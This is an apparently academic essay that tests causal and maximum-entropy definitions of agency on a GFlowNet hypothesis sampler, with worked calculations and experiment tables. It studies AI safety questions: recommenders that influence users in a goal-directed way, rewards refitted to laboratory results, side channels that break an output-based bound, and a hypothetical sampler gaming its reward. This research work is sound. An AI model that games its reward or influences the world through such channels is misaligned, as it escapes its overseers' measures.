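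It doesn't follow that the sampler isn't an agent. He et al. cite work in which a program that took the action with the highest value under a random policy competed with a leading reinforcement learning algorithm in several standard games. Values learned from aimless behaviour can evidently support quite purposeful play. The expected-utility criterion is also an "as if" criterion, so it doesn't depend on how the policy was calculated. But we can't infer that something searched for the best policy just because the policy is soft-optimal. If we care about that search, or about how the sampler responds to a changed reward, we need a criterion that covers how the policy came about as well as the policy itself.

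## The causal definition: would the policy adapt if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had other effects on the world. A policy can be optimal by accident without meeting this definition. The paper gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe, but would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

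The loaded die meets the soft criterion but not this definition, because it would show six half of the time whatever a six led to. This extra strictness means that to apply the definition, one has to change the consequences of a system's actions and see whether its policy changes too, instead of just watching it behave.

### The mouse and the cheese

A causal graph makes such experiments precise. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second when all other variables are held fixed.

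In the main example of *Discovering Agents*, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability $p=0.75$ it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse's decision $D$ affects its position $X$, which affects its utility $U$. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. The mouse gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$ if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left, so it should choose right.

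$D$, $X$ and $U$ are object-level variables, which take new values on every trial. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, which sets how the object-level variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism $\tilde X$ is the slipperiness of the ice, $\tilde U$ is the usual location of the cheese, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule. A graph that shows both kinds of variable is a mechanised causal graph.

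An object-level intervention changes one trial after the mouse has settled on its rule, for instance when the experimenter picks the mouse up and moves it. A mechanism intervention changes every trial and gives the mouse time to learn. If the experimenter lowers $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that learns this will change its rule, so the graph has an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. Lowering $p$ to 0.25 has the same effect, so there is also an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$. These arrows point the opposite way from the object-level arrows because the mouse learns its rule from the consequences of its decisions.

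### Decisions and utilities

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. To capture this, Kenton and colleagues label some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter has removed every effect of $W$ on later variables. $W$ then matters for its own sake.
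- $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter has removed every effect of $V$ on later variables. $V$ then adapts because of what it brings about.

The arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule meets both conditions. Nothing in the graph comes after $U$, so there is nothing to remove, and a mouse whose choices no longer affected its position would have no reason to change its rule. The arrow from the ice mechanism fails the first condition, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position made no difference to whether it got the cheese.

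The agency-identification algorithm then labels $V$ a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and $W$ a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them. For the mouse, it finds one decision, $D$, and one utility, $U$.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent maximises expected utility whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms. If any of the assumptions fails, the procedure can label something a decision that isn't one. Kenton's *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, the abstract of the journal version, claims only that the algorithm discovers agents given a set of variables and under certain assumptions.

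### Thermostats and trained policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. Most trained policies would change only if somebody retrained them in the new environment, so a trained policy is generally not an agent, while the training process is. They admit that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it.

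The two halves of this verdict seem to me less equal than they look on paper.

Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, made a similar point in the comments on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022). He wrote that a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers and a spinal reflex from evolution, whereas "proper agents", such as humans, can adapt to a new environment without anyone or anything remaking them.

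### The sampler's mechanised graph

Kenton and colleagues do not discuss GFlowNets, so applying their procedure to one means choosing the variables first. Four are enough for the four-hypothesis example: the route, which is the sequence of construction steps the sampler takes; the hypothesis; the reward; and what a laboratory does after reading the printout. The route determines the hypothesis, so an object-level arrow runs from one to the other. The hypothesis determines the reward and affects the laboratory's response, so object-level arrows run from it to both.

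Each of these variables has a mechanism. The route's mechanism is the forward policy, and the hypothesis's is the construction rule, which fixes what each step builds. The reward's mechanism is the reward function, and the laboratory's is how the staff handle each printed hypothesis. To test for agency, we change each of the last three mechanisms and see whether the forward policy adapts.

**Changing the reward.** Suppose again that new data cut the reward for "both" from 4 to 1. Only the retrained sampler responds. At the first step, its new policy stops with probability 1/5, adds a with probability 1/2 and adds b with probability 3/10. The probability of adding a first was also 1/2 before the change, so an experimenter who watched only that probability would miss the adaptation. The next step reveals it, because the probability of stopping after a rises from 1/2 to 4/5.

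**Changing what a step builds.** Suppose a programmer swaps two pieces of code so that the step that used to add "a" now adds "b", and vice versa, and suppose the network's only input is the steps taken so far. This case corresponds to the rewired heater. The frozen sampler chooses steps with the same probabilities as before, so it now produces "b" a quarter of the time and "a" an eighth of the time, although "a" has twice the reward. Retraining swaps the two steps' probabilities, and the samples match the posterior again.

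Suppose the laboratory tests a fresh cell culture whenever the sampler prints "both", and the results so far have left the rewards at 1, 2, 1 and 4. The staff then start adding a stimulant that switches on both mechanisms in those cultures, so printing "both" now has a different effect. The frozen sampler doesn't respond. The sampler with its training doesn't respond either, because its reward comes from a stored dataset to which results from the new cultures are never added.

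The outcome changes if the developers refit the reward to the laboratory's results. Suppose the model doesn't account for the stimulant, so the results from the stimulated cultures double the likelihood of "both" relative to the other hypotheses. The reward for "both" then rises from 4 to 8 and the total from 8 to 12, so the retrained sampler produces "both" two thirds of the time.

| Change | Frozen sampler | Sampler with its training | Deployed pipeline with refitted reward |
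|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for "both" falls from 4 to 1 | No: "both" stays at 1/2 | Yes: "both" falls to 1/5 | Yes: "both" falls to 1/5 |
| Steps for a and b swap | No: "a" falls to 1/8, "b" rises to 1/4 | Yes: "a" returns to 1/4, "b" to 1/8 | Yes: "a" returns to 1/4, "b" to 1/8 |
| Laboratory stimulates the cells when it reads "both" | No: "both" stays at 1/2 | No: "both" stays at 1/2 | Yes: "both" rises to 2/3 |

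A deployed pipeline whose reward stays tied to the old dataset gives the same results as the middle column, however many people read its output. But people are agents by this definition, so if the pipeline is defined to include a biologist who would stop using the sampler once it became useless, it passes the test because of her. The table therefore counts only changes in the sampler's own policy.

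### Checking the labels

The formal test requires a response to an intervention and also requires the arrow to be terminal. For the sampler with its training, the arrow from the reward function to the forward policy meets both conditions for being terminal. The first holds automatically because nothing comes after the reward in the graph. The second requires the policy to stop responding to the reward function when its steps no longer affect which hypothesis it reaches. Suppose that each route ends in a random hypothesis, whatever steps it contains. The average loss is then lowest when $\log\big(Z_\theta P_F(\tau)/P_B(\tau)\big)$ equals the average of $\log R$ for every route $\tau$, where $P_F(\tau)$ and $P_B(\tau)$ are the products of the forward and backward probabilities along it. That average is the same for all routes, so $Z_\theta$ absorbs it. Training therefore leads the policy to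 stop at the start with probability 1/4 and add a or b with probability 3/8 each, whatever the reward function. This meets the second condition, so the algorithm would label the route a decision and the reward a utility.

The arrow from the construction rule is, less expectedly, terminal, unlike the corresponding arrow from the ice in the mouse example. The test is to give all four hypotheses the same reward, so that the reward no longer depends on which one the sampler builds. The retrained sampler produces each hypothesis a quarter of the time, and its first-step probabilities are again 1/4 for stopping, 3/8 for adding a and 3/8 for adding b. If the construction rule then changes so that adding a after b does nothing and the result is just "b", retraining with a uniform backward policy for the new graph gives 1/4 for stopping, 1/2 for adding a and 1/4 for adding b. A reward maximiser would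 have no reason to change its policy, since every route gives the same reward. The sampler changes because it is trained to produce distinct hypotheses equally often, and there is now only one route to "both".

The response disappears once the routes have no effect on the hypothesis, so this arrow is terminal as well. The algorithm would therefore label the hypothesis a utility, along with the reward. This fits a GFlowNet's target, which is a distribution over hypotheses. But the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the sampler, because a preference for an even spread violates the assumption that agents maximise expected utility. The labels indicate what the policy responds to, but they don't prove that the sampler is an agent.

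Another of the five assumptions is easier to meet. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one, so that it never switches without a reason. A fixed backward policy guarantees this for a perfectly trained GFlowNet, because only one forward policy then fits the rewards. If the network learns its backward policy, two training runs with identical rewards could end in different forward policies, and an experimenter might mistake the difference for adaptation.

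### Rewards fitted to results

In the laboratory case, the pipeline responds only along a path through the reward function. To find an arrow, the procedure holds every other mechanism fixed, including the reward function, and the stimulant then makes no difference to the policy. So there is no direct arrow from the laboratory to the policy.

Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern in a content recommender. An earlier proposal tried to stop recommenders from pushing users towards extreme, more predictable opinions. It scored each recommendation by the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicted, not by actual clicks. This looks safe on the ordinary causal graph, because the user's changed opinions do not affect the score. But developers commonly fit such models to past clicks, so if users reacted differently to what they saw, the predictions would change and so would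 the trained policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this dependence as the recommender influencing users in a goal-directed way.

Developers could make the same mistake with a hypothesis sampler by assuming that a reward computed from a file is isolated from the world. The sampler can influence that reward if the file grows with each round of experiments it has suggested. Jain and colleagues describe such a loop, in which scientists analyse data, generate hypotheses, design experiments and collect new data, and they propose GFlowNets for every stage except carrying out the experiments. Whether the causal definition counts the result as an agent with respect to the laboratory depends on how the developers maintain the dataset, which nobody could determine by inspecting the network or its loss.

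The whole loop might also have a goal that none of its parts has. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) warn in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that several simpler agents might inadvertently form a collective agent with its own goals. Their criterion is whether the group's joint actions can be viewed as rational and goal-directed, so applying it here would mean testing the laboratory and the sampler together.

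### Conditional GFlowNets

So far the sampler has adapted only through retraining, but a conditional GFlowNet can adapt without it. Its developers train it on many datasets and give it the dataset $D$ as an extra input, so its forward policy is $P_F(s'\mid s,D)$ and one set of weights covers every dataset in the training range. If the biologist enters the new result, the probability of "both" drops immediately from 1/2 to 1/5 without any change to the weights.

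We could say that this sampler has adapted and is therefore closer to one of Everitt's proper agents. We could also say that it has computed one fixed function of its input, as a thermostat does when the temperature falls. The ordinary sampler likewise behaves differently in state a than in state b, and that doesn't count as a change of policy.

The second condition for a terminal arrow helps to decide between these readings. Suppose again that every route ends in a random hypothesis, so the steps no longer affect the outcome. In this case the sampler together with its training settled on one policy for all rewards, but the frozen conditional sampler does not. When its input changes, its probability of stopping after a still goes from 1/2 to 4/5, because it responds to the description of the reward whether or not its steps have consequences. The arrow is therefore not terminal, and the algorithm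 finds no decision. The conditional sampler also fails the swap, because nothing in its input indicates that the steps for a and b have changed places.

Developers could train a network on many construction rules as well as many datasets, and describe the current rule in its input. With its weights frozen, this network could handle both the swap and the useless steps, at least for rules like those used in training. It would pass the tests that the simpler network fails and still be a fixed function, so being a fixed function cannot by itself rule out agency. Similarly, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, place language models at the highest of four levels of adaptation, partly because users can teach them things in the prompt, which also leaves the weights unchanged.

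Here the definition depends heavily on how somebody draws the graph, because it doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. If the description of the reward is an object-level variable that the sampler observes, the policy is the whole function from inputs to steps, which never changes. If the description belongs to a mechanism, the policy is the table of steps for one description, which changes with the description. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism using the example of a mouse that sees where the cheese is and walks towards it. The algorithm finds an agent if the example is drawn with mechanism variables and no agent if it is drawn without them, though the two models are essentially the same.

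In a comment on Kenton's post, Ryan Carey asked a related question about what counts as a policy in a physical system. Everitt answered that repeated trials provide a natural division. An appendix to the paper gives the example of a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on what happened in the first. A mechanism intervention is then a change that applies in every round, and the response is the policy the program settles on after learning.

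This works well for a GFlowNet that developers retrain between rounds, but less well for systems that change course immediately. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objected that people can switch policy after a single event, so we can't assume that mechanisms stay fixed within a round. A conditional GFlowNet responds just as quickly but without reflection, so the timing of its response doesn't show whether it adapts as a person does. Removing the effects of its steps is a better test, because it shows whether the response depends on those effects.

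### Is every learner an agent?

The sampler with its training passes much of the causal test, but so does almost anything that learns. By this standard, a line of best fit, together with the least-squares program that fits it to measurements, is an agent that pursues accuracy. Its decision is the prediction, and its utility is the negative squared error. If the measurements change, the refitted line changes. If the predictions no longer affected the error, the program would have no basis for choosing one line over another.

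Kenton and colleagues accept results of this sort. One of their examples is an actor-critic system, a common reinforcement learning design in which an "actor" picks actions and a "critic" predicts their rewards. Their procedure identifies both as agents and gives the critic the utility $-(R-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is its prediction and $R$ the actual reward. The trajectory balance loss is also a squared error. If we treat the choice of network weights as the decision and the negative loss as the utility, a GFlowNet's training program is an agent in the same sense as the critic. This description fits the theorem better than the earlier one, because an ideal training program minimises its loss, whereas the sampler does not maximise its reward.

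The procedure can even label a thermometer a decision. It does so if the graph contains the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, because the thermometer's makers would have built it differently for another temperature scale. If the graph also contains the blueprint, the procedure labels the blueprint the decision instead. Since thermometers can count as agents by this definition, the same verdict about a GFlowNet is no reason for alarm.

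The best reply is that the list of variables to which the policy adapts matters more than the bare verdict. Kenton and colleagues describe adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence on a particular variable, and *Agency from a causal perspective* suggests defining a system's goal by the mechanism changes to which it adapts. A line of best fit adapts only to changes in the measurements. The sampler, taken together with its training, adapts to changes in the reward function and the construction rule. It is very easy to retarget, since the same training works for any positive reward, but it doesn't respond to what happens when its hypotheses are tested in the laboratory. The refitted pipeline does respond to this, and an engineer could check the difference by experiment.

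*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition and adds a requirement that supports the same conclusion: a model of how actions relate to outcomes. GFlowNet training has a perfect model of this kind for the construction graph, which specifies what every sequence of steps builds, but no model of what happens after somebody reads the result.

This reply is incomplete, because a policy can adapt to its effects without trying to bring them about. In the laboratory example, the pipeline raised the share of "both" to two thirds because the evidence for "both" had become stronger. A system pursuing a high reward would have printed "both" every time, to get the reward of 8 and to keep receiving stimulated cultures. The causal test detects a response in either case. Under its full assumptions, it would exclude the pipeline, which doesn't maximise expected reward, but it would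 also exclude any agent that pursues a goal imperfectly. A test that allows for imperfect pursuit has to compare the size and direction of the response with those expected if the policy had the supposed goal.

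## Maximum entropy goal-directedness, calculated for a GFlowNet

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better than random guessing we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function. MacDermott and colleagues based it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG gives a number rather than the causal definition's yes or no, and it allows for systems that pursue their goals imperfectly, whereas the causal definition's guarantee covers only agents that maximise perfectly.

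### From a utility function to a prediction

To score a policy this way, we need to know what behaviour a utility function predicts. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. Such a model assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. A model in which the system always takes the best option would be too strict, because one mistake would refute it.

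When a system chooses step by step and sees the current state, these models are exactly the soft-optimal policies. They differ only in a rationality parameter $\beta$, which is the inverse of the entropy weight $\lambda$. At $\beta=0$ the model chooses at random, at large positive values it nearly always takes the best option, and at large negative values the worst. The score of a policy $\pi$ for a known utility function $U$ is

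$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log \pi_\beta(d_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A_t|}\Big)\Big],$$

where $d_t$ is the choice at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state, $|A_t|$ is the number of options and $\pi_\beta$ is the soft-optimal policy for $U$ with rationality $\beta$. The first logarithm measures how well the model predicts the choice, and the second how well a uniform guess does. The best $\beta$ is the one at which the model's average utility equals the real policy's.

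MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. The best model, with $\beta=\log 2$, also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability for the mouse's choices is −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the same utility function.

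If we don't know the utility function, we can take the highest score over a class of candidates. We can also name some target variables and allow every utility function over their values. In the mouse and cheese example, this effectively gives three utility functions, in which the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

MEG solves the problem of units that ruled out $\log R$ as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Doubling a utility function doesn't change the score, because halving the rationality parameter then restores the same predictions. MacDermott and colleagues show that if rationality were fixed at 1, doubling the utility would improve the model's average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018 for a mouse that always gets the cheese, even though neither the mouse nor its preferences had changed.

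The score provably lies between zero and the sum of $\log|A_t|$ over all choices. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and a policy that is uniquely optimal for the utility function scores the maximum. The maximum grows with the number of choices because a longer task can provide more evidence that success was not due to chance.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step there is a 30% chance that wind also pushes it up one square. The goal gives a reward of 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

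*Measuring Goal-Directedness* scored each policy in two ways. The known-utility score used the environment's own reward. The unknown-utility score used a small neural network, trained by gradient descent to find the utility function that best predicted the policy. In one experiment, the agent acted at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise took the optimal action.

| Chance ε of a random action | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
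|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores correctly fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random. In the other experiment, the policies were optimal and the size of the goal varied from one to four squares. Larger goals were easier to reach.

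| Squares in the goal | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an easier goal provides less evidence of deliberate pursuit, because more policies do well at it. The known-utility scores mostly support this, though they rise again at four squares. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its path better than the real goal does.

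The tables also show that a little randomness sharply lowers the known-utility score. The optimal policy for a one-square goal scores 37.8, but taking random actions on a tenth of the steps reduces this to 2.4. This is probably because a soft-optimal model makes serious mistakes much less often than harmless ones, whereas the tested policy was as likely to step off the cliff as to make any other wrong move. The unknown-utility score is only a lower bound, because gradient descent may miss the best utility function. That is probably why it is lower than the known-utility score for the one-square goal.

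### The GFlowNet as its own best model

MacDermott and colleagues don't apply MEG to a GFlowNet, so we calculated the following scores ourselves from their definition and the step probabilities of the four-hypothesis example.

For most systems, the search for the best $\beta$ and the best utility finds a model that only roughly resembles the policy. A GFlowNet is a special case. By the theorem of Tiapkin and colleagues, its forward policy is itself soft-optimal with $\beta=1$ for a utility that adds $\log R$ to the backward-policy terms. The GFlowNet is therefore already in the family of models from which MEG picks, and no model predicts a policy better than the policy itself. Its score for this utility is

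$$\mathrm{MEG}(P_F)=\mathbb E_{P_F}\Big[\sum_t \log\frac{P_F(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)}{1/|A_t|}\Big].$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the sampler from a network that picks every step uniformly at random. Anyone with access to the step probabilities can estimate it by sampling paths and averaging.

The backward-policy terms assign utility to routes as well as to hypotheses. We can drop them if all routes to the same hypothesis are equally likely, because a utility over hypotheses then describes the policy completely. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives a backward policy that makes these routes equally likely by choosing each state's predecessor with probability proportional to the number of routes leading to that predecessor. In the example, this policy is uniform. It is also uniform for a sampler that adds arrows to a causal graph one at a time, because adding the same arrows in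 any order produces the same graph.

MEG is defined for a fixed number of choices, with a fixed number of options for each. In the example, the sampler has three options at the start and two after adding one mechanism, but none after stopping at once. Without a correction, the most random policy would give more probability to adding a mechanism only because this leads to another choice. We therefore add a dummy choice between two meaningless options after an early stop. The sampler and its models then always choose among three options, followed by two, and the maximum score is $\log 3+\log 2=\log 6\approx1.79$ nats.

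### Scores for the four-hypothesis sampler

The next table compares each route's probability under the trained sampler with its probability under random steps. Each route contributes its probability under the sampler times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

| Route | Sampler | Random steps | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop at once ("neither") | 1/8 | 1/3 | −0.1226 |
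| add a, then stop | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.1014 |
| add b, then stop | 1/8 | 1/6 | −0.0360 |
| add a, then b ("both") | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.1014 |
| add b, then a ("both") | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.1014 |

The total is 0.146 nats, about 8% of the maximum. No utility function over the four hypotheses gives a higher score. The sampler takes many paths that a random network would also take, so its behaviour provides little evidence of a goal.

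The scores for some simpler utility functions are lower.

| Utility function | Best rationality β | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| best fit over the four hypotheses | 1 | 0.146 |
| log R | 0.74 | 0.106 |
| R | 0.31 | 0.090 |
| 1 for "both", 0 for the rest | 0.69 | 0.059 |

$\log R$ isn't the best fit, even though the designers trained the sampler on those rewards. At its best-fitting rationality, the model for $\log R$ produces "a" too rarely and "neither" too often. Its probabilities for "neither", "a", "b" and "both" are about 0.20, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.54, while the sampler's are 0.125, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5.

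The discrepancy arises because uncorrected soft-optimal models are biased towards hypotheses with more routes. If "a" and "both" had equal utility, the model would produce "both" twice as often, because it has two routes and "a" has one. The sampler does produce "both" twice as often as "a", so the best-fitting utility ranks them equal, although the reward for "both" is twice as high. To find this utility, we first divide each sampling probability by the number of routes, counting two for "neither" because of the dummy choice, which gives 1/16, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. We then take the logarithm of each result.

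Deleu and colleagues correct soft reinforcement learning for the number of routes, but MEG's models of goal pursuit don't include this correction. When MEG is used to score a sampler that does include it, the correction counts as a preference.

Without the dummy choice, the best-fit score is still 0.146 and "a" and "both" still rank equally, but the score for $\log R$ rises to 0.135.

### A flat reward still scores

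A sampler with no preference among hypotheses shows the effect of the correction more clearly. If every hypothesis has a reward of 1, the perfect sampler produces each a quarter of the time. Its score is

$$\log 6-\log 4-\tfrac12\log 2\approx 0.059\ \text{nats}.$$

Random steps would produce "neither" and "both" a third of the time each, and "a" and "b" a sixth of the time each. To produce all four equally often, the sampler has to take some steps more often than others, and under MEG this is evidence of a goal. The best-fitting utility ranks "a" and "b" above the other two, a preference that is not in the reward.

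The effect grows with the size of the graph. If a sampler can choose any subset of thirty mechanisms and picks its steps at random, all subset sizes from 0 to 30 are equally likely. A sampler with a flat reward mostly produces subsets of about fifteen, because far more subsets have roughly that size. The flat-reward sampler's score is $\log 31$ minus the entropy of its subset size, about $3.43-2.43=1.0$ nat. This is small compared with the maximum of about 78, but seven times the score of the four-hypothesis sampler that learned from data.

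The next table gives the best-fit score for other rewards, with perfect training and a uniform backward policy each time.

| Rewards for neither, a, b, both | What they represent | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | the untrained network's own frequencies | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | a flat reward | 0.059 |
| 4, 2, 2, 1 | the prior alone | 0.134 |
| 1, 2, 1, 4 | the posterior in the example | 0.146 |
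| 1, 2, 1, 1 | new data that weaken "both" | 0.182 |
| 1, 4, 1, 16 | the example's rewards squared | 0.434 |
| 1, 16, 1, 256 | the example's rewards to the fourth power | 0.871 |
| all weight on "both" | rewards sharpened without limit | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |

MEG does better than the bare soft-optimality criterion on the untrained network, which is soft-optimal for the rewards 2, 1, 1 and 2 but has a MEG of zero. As expected, MEG also rises when sharper rewards bring the sampler closer to always choosing the best hypothesis.

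Other parts of the ranking are hard to interpret as degrees of purpose. When new data weaken "both", the posterior becomes more even and the sampler's output less predictable, yet the score rises from 0.146 to 0.182 because the new posterior is further from what random steps would produce. A policy that always builds "both" scores only 1.10, because a utility over hypotheses can't be used to predict which route the policy will take. A policy that always builds "a" scores the full 1.79, because only one route leads to "a".

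### A score for its own output

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on the choice of target variables. With a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when the target variables are its own actions. They therefore consider scoring a language model against the text it outputs uninformative. A hypothesis is likewise the GFlowNet's own output, and the construction steps determine it completely.

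The loaded die that shows six half of the time has six options, so its maximum score is also $\log 6$. With the face it shows as the target, it scores 0.29 nats, twice as much as the GFlowNet. If 0.146 nats were a reason to attribute a goal to the GFlowNet, the die's score would be a stronger reason to attribute one to the die. Both scores measure only how far an output distribution is from a random baseline.

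The score also depends on how finely we describe the outcome. The sampler's best score is 0.059 if we record only whether it produced "both", and 0.146 if we record which of the four hypotheses it produced. If the designers choose the other backward policy, which traces three quarters of "both" to a, the score over hypotheses remains 0.146, but the score over routes rises to 0.211. The additional 0.065 nats come entirely from a design choice that does not affect which hypotheses the sampler produces.

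Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise this dependence as a general objection. They ask how we could distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants this particular piece, or one that wants only to stop being hungry. They conclude that a goal-directedness score can't be considered objective, since it indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. The sampler's scores support the narrower point that a policy has no single score until somebody chooses the outcomes. But once that choice is explicit, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same number. MacDermott and colleagues also present the score in relative terms, as the evidence that a given set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness.

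### Outcomes that the sampler cannot affect

Measuring the sampler against outcomes in the world is more informative. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for any utility function that the system's decisions can't influence. In that case every policy achieves the same average utility, so the only model left is the uniformly random policy, which by definition is no better than random guessing.

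The sampler prints "both" more often than random steps would because the data support it, so its output probably carries information about the mechanisms at work in the biologist's cell. But printing a hypothesis doesn't change the cell, so the sampler's score for the true mechanism is zero. MEG therefore distinguishes a system that tracks a fact from one that brings it about, at least if the causal graph is right. If nobody reads the output, the score is also zero for every outcome in the laboratory.

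Rajcic and Søgaard object that a zero of this kind is also the highest possible score. If the mouse's grid contains no cheese, every way of moving scores zero, so all are equally goal-directed towards cheese. They are right that the zero doesn't show what the mouse would do if there were cheese, because no behaviour in this grid could be evidence either way. Similarly, an isolated sampler's score is no evidence of how it would behave if a laboratory acted on its output.

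### A limit on goals in the world

Once somebody does act on the output, a further theorem of MacDermott and colleagues sets a limit. Let $D$ be the system's decisions, $T$ some outcome in the world and $S$ a set of variables between them. If $D$ and $T$ are independent once we know $S$, then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D)\le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D).$$

For the GFlowNet, $D$ is the sequence of construction steps and $S$ is the printed hypothesis. If the steps are related to later events only through the hypothesis, the score for any outcome in the world can't exceed the score for the output, which is 0.146 nats in the example.

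The proof turns any goal about the world into a goal about the output. Given a utility function $U_T$ over outcomes, we assign each output $s$ the average utility of what follows it:

$$U_S(s)=\sum_t P(T=t\mid S=s)\,U_T(t).$$

Every policy then has the same average utility under $U_S$ as under $U_T$, so both utility functions lead to the same models of goal pursuit. The output's score is the maximum over all utility functions defined on the output, including $U_S$. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that evidence of a distant goal must also appear in the nearer variables through which the system pursues it.

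Suppose the laboratory stimulates its cells whenever the sampler prints "both". Any utility function over stimulation then corresponds to one that distinguishes "both" from the other three hypotheses, so the sampler's score for stimulation is 0.059 nats, which is below the limit.

The score would be the same if the staff stimulated the cells on 51% of days after reading "both" and on 50% of other days. The utilities of the outputs would then differ only slightly, but MEG does not depend on their scale, so a higher $\beta$ would compensate exactly. The score drops to zero only if the output makes no difference. MEG therefore measures how well a goal predicts the system's choices, not how much influence those choices have.

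A limit is also more useful the lower it is. In Tiapkin and colleagues' molecule task, each state has between 100 and 2,000 options, so each step can add between 4.6 and 7.6 nats to the maximum. A sampler that builds long, specific objects can easily score tens of nats for its output, and a limit that high would exclude very little. The theorem is more useful for a sampler whose output stays close to random steps, but few people would want to use such a sampler.

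### How the limit can fail

The theorem requires the output to block every connection between the construction steps and the outcome, including common causes. Otherwise, the score for the outcome can be higher than the score for the output, as it is for the mouse. Here the output is the direction in which the mouse moves, and the outcome is whether it gets the cheese. The mouse goes left half of the time and right half of the time, so no preference for a direction predicts its choices and its score for direction is zero. Its score for the cheese is higher, at 0.19, because it chooses a direction using the position of the cheese, which also determines the outcome.

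The same may be true of a conditional GFlowNet, which takes the dataset as an input. Suppose it receives the original data and the data that weaken "both" equally often. Its score is 0.113 nats for the hypothesis alone and 0.164 nats for the hypothesis together with the dataset. If the laboratory consults the same dataset when it decides what to test, 0.113 is no longer a valid limit for what happens in the laboratory. Including the dataset in $S$ repairs the argument and raises the limit to 0.164.

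Side channels, meaning effects of the construction steps that don't pass through the printed hypothesis, also violate the condition. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the Scientist AI with a learned component that proposes statements relevant to a question. Its role is similar to that of a GFlowNet that samples explanations. The system can return these statements with its answer, so a user may react to the explanation as well as the probability. Surrounding code may also query databases, run simulations or call other programs. To apply the theorem, we would have to count the answer, the explanation and every external call as output.

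The limit applies to a frozen sampler that runs once, but not automatically to a deployed pipeline that runs over many rounds. If laboratory results from one round change the sampler's weights in the next, they directly influence later construction steps, and this connection remains even when the earlier outputs are known. Bengio and colleagues require that the predictor's deployed outputs never generate training signals, which would remove this connection.

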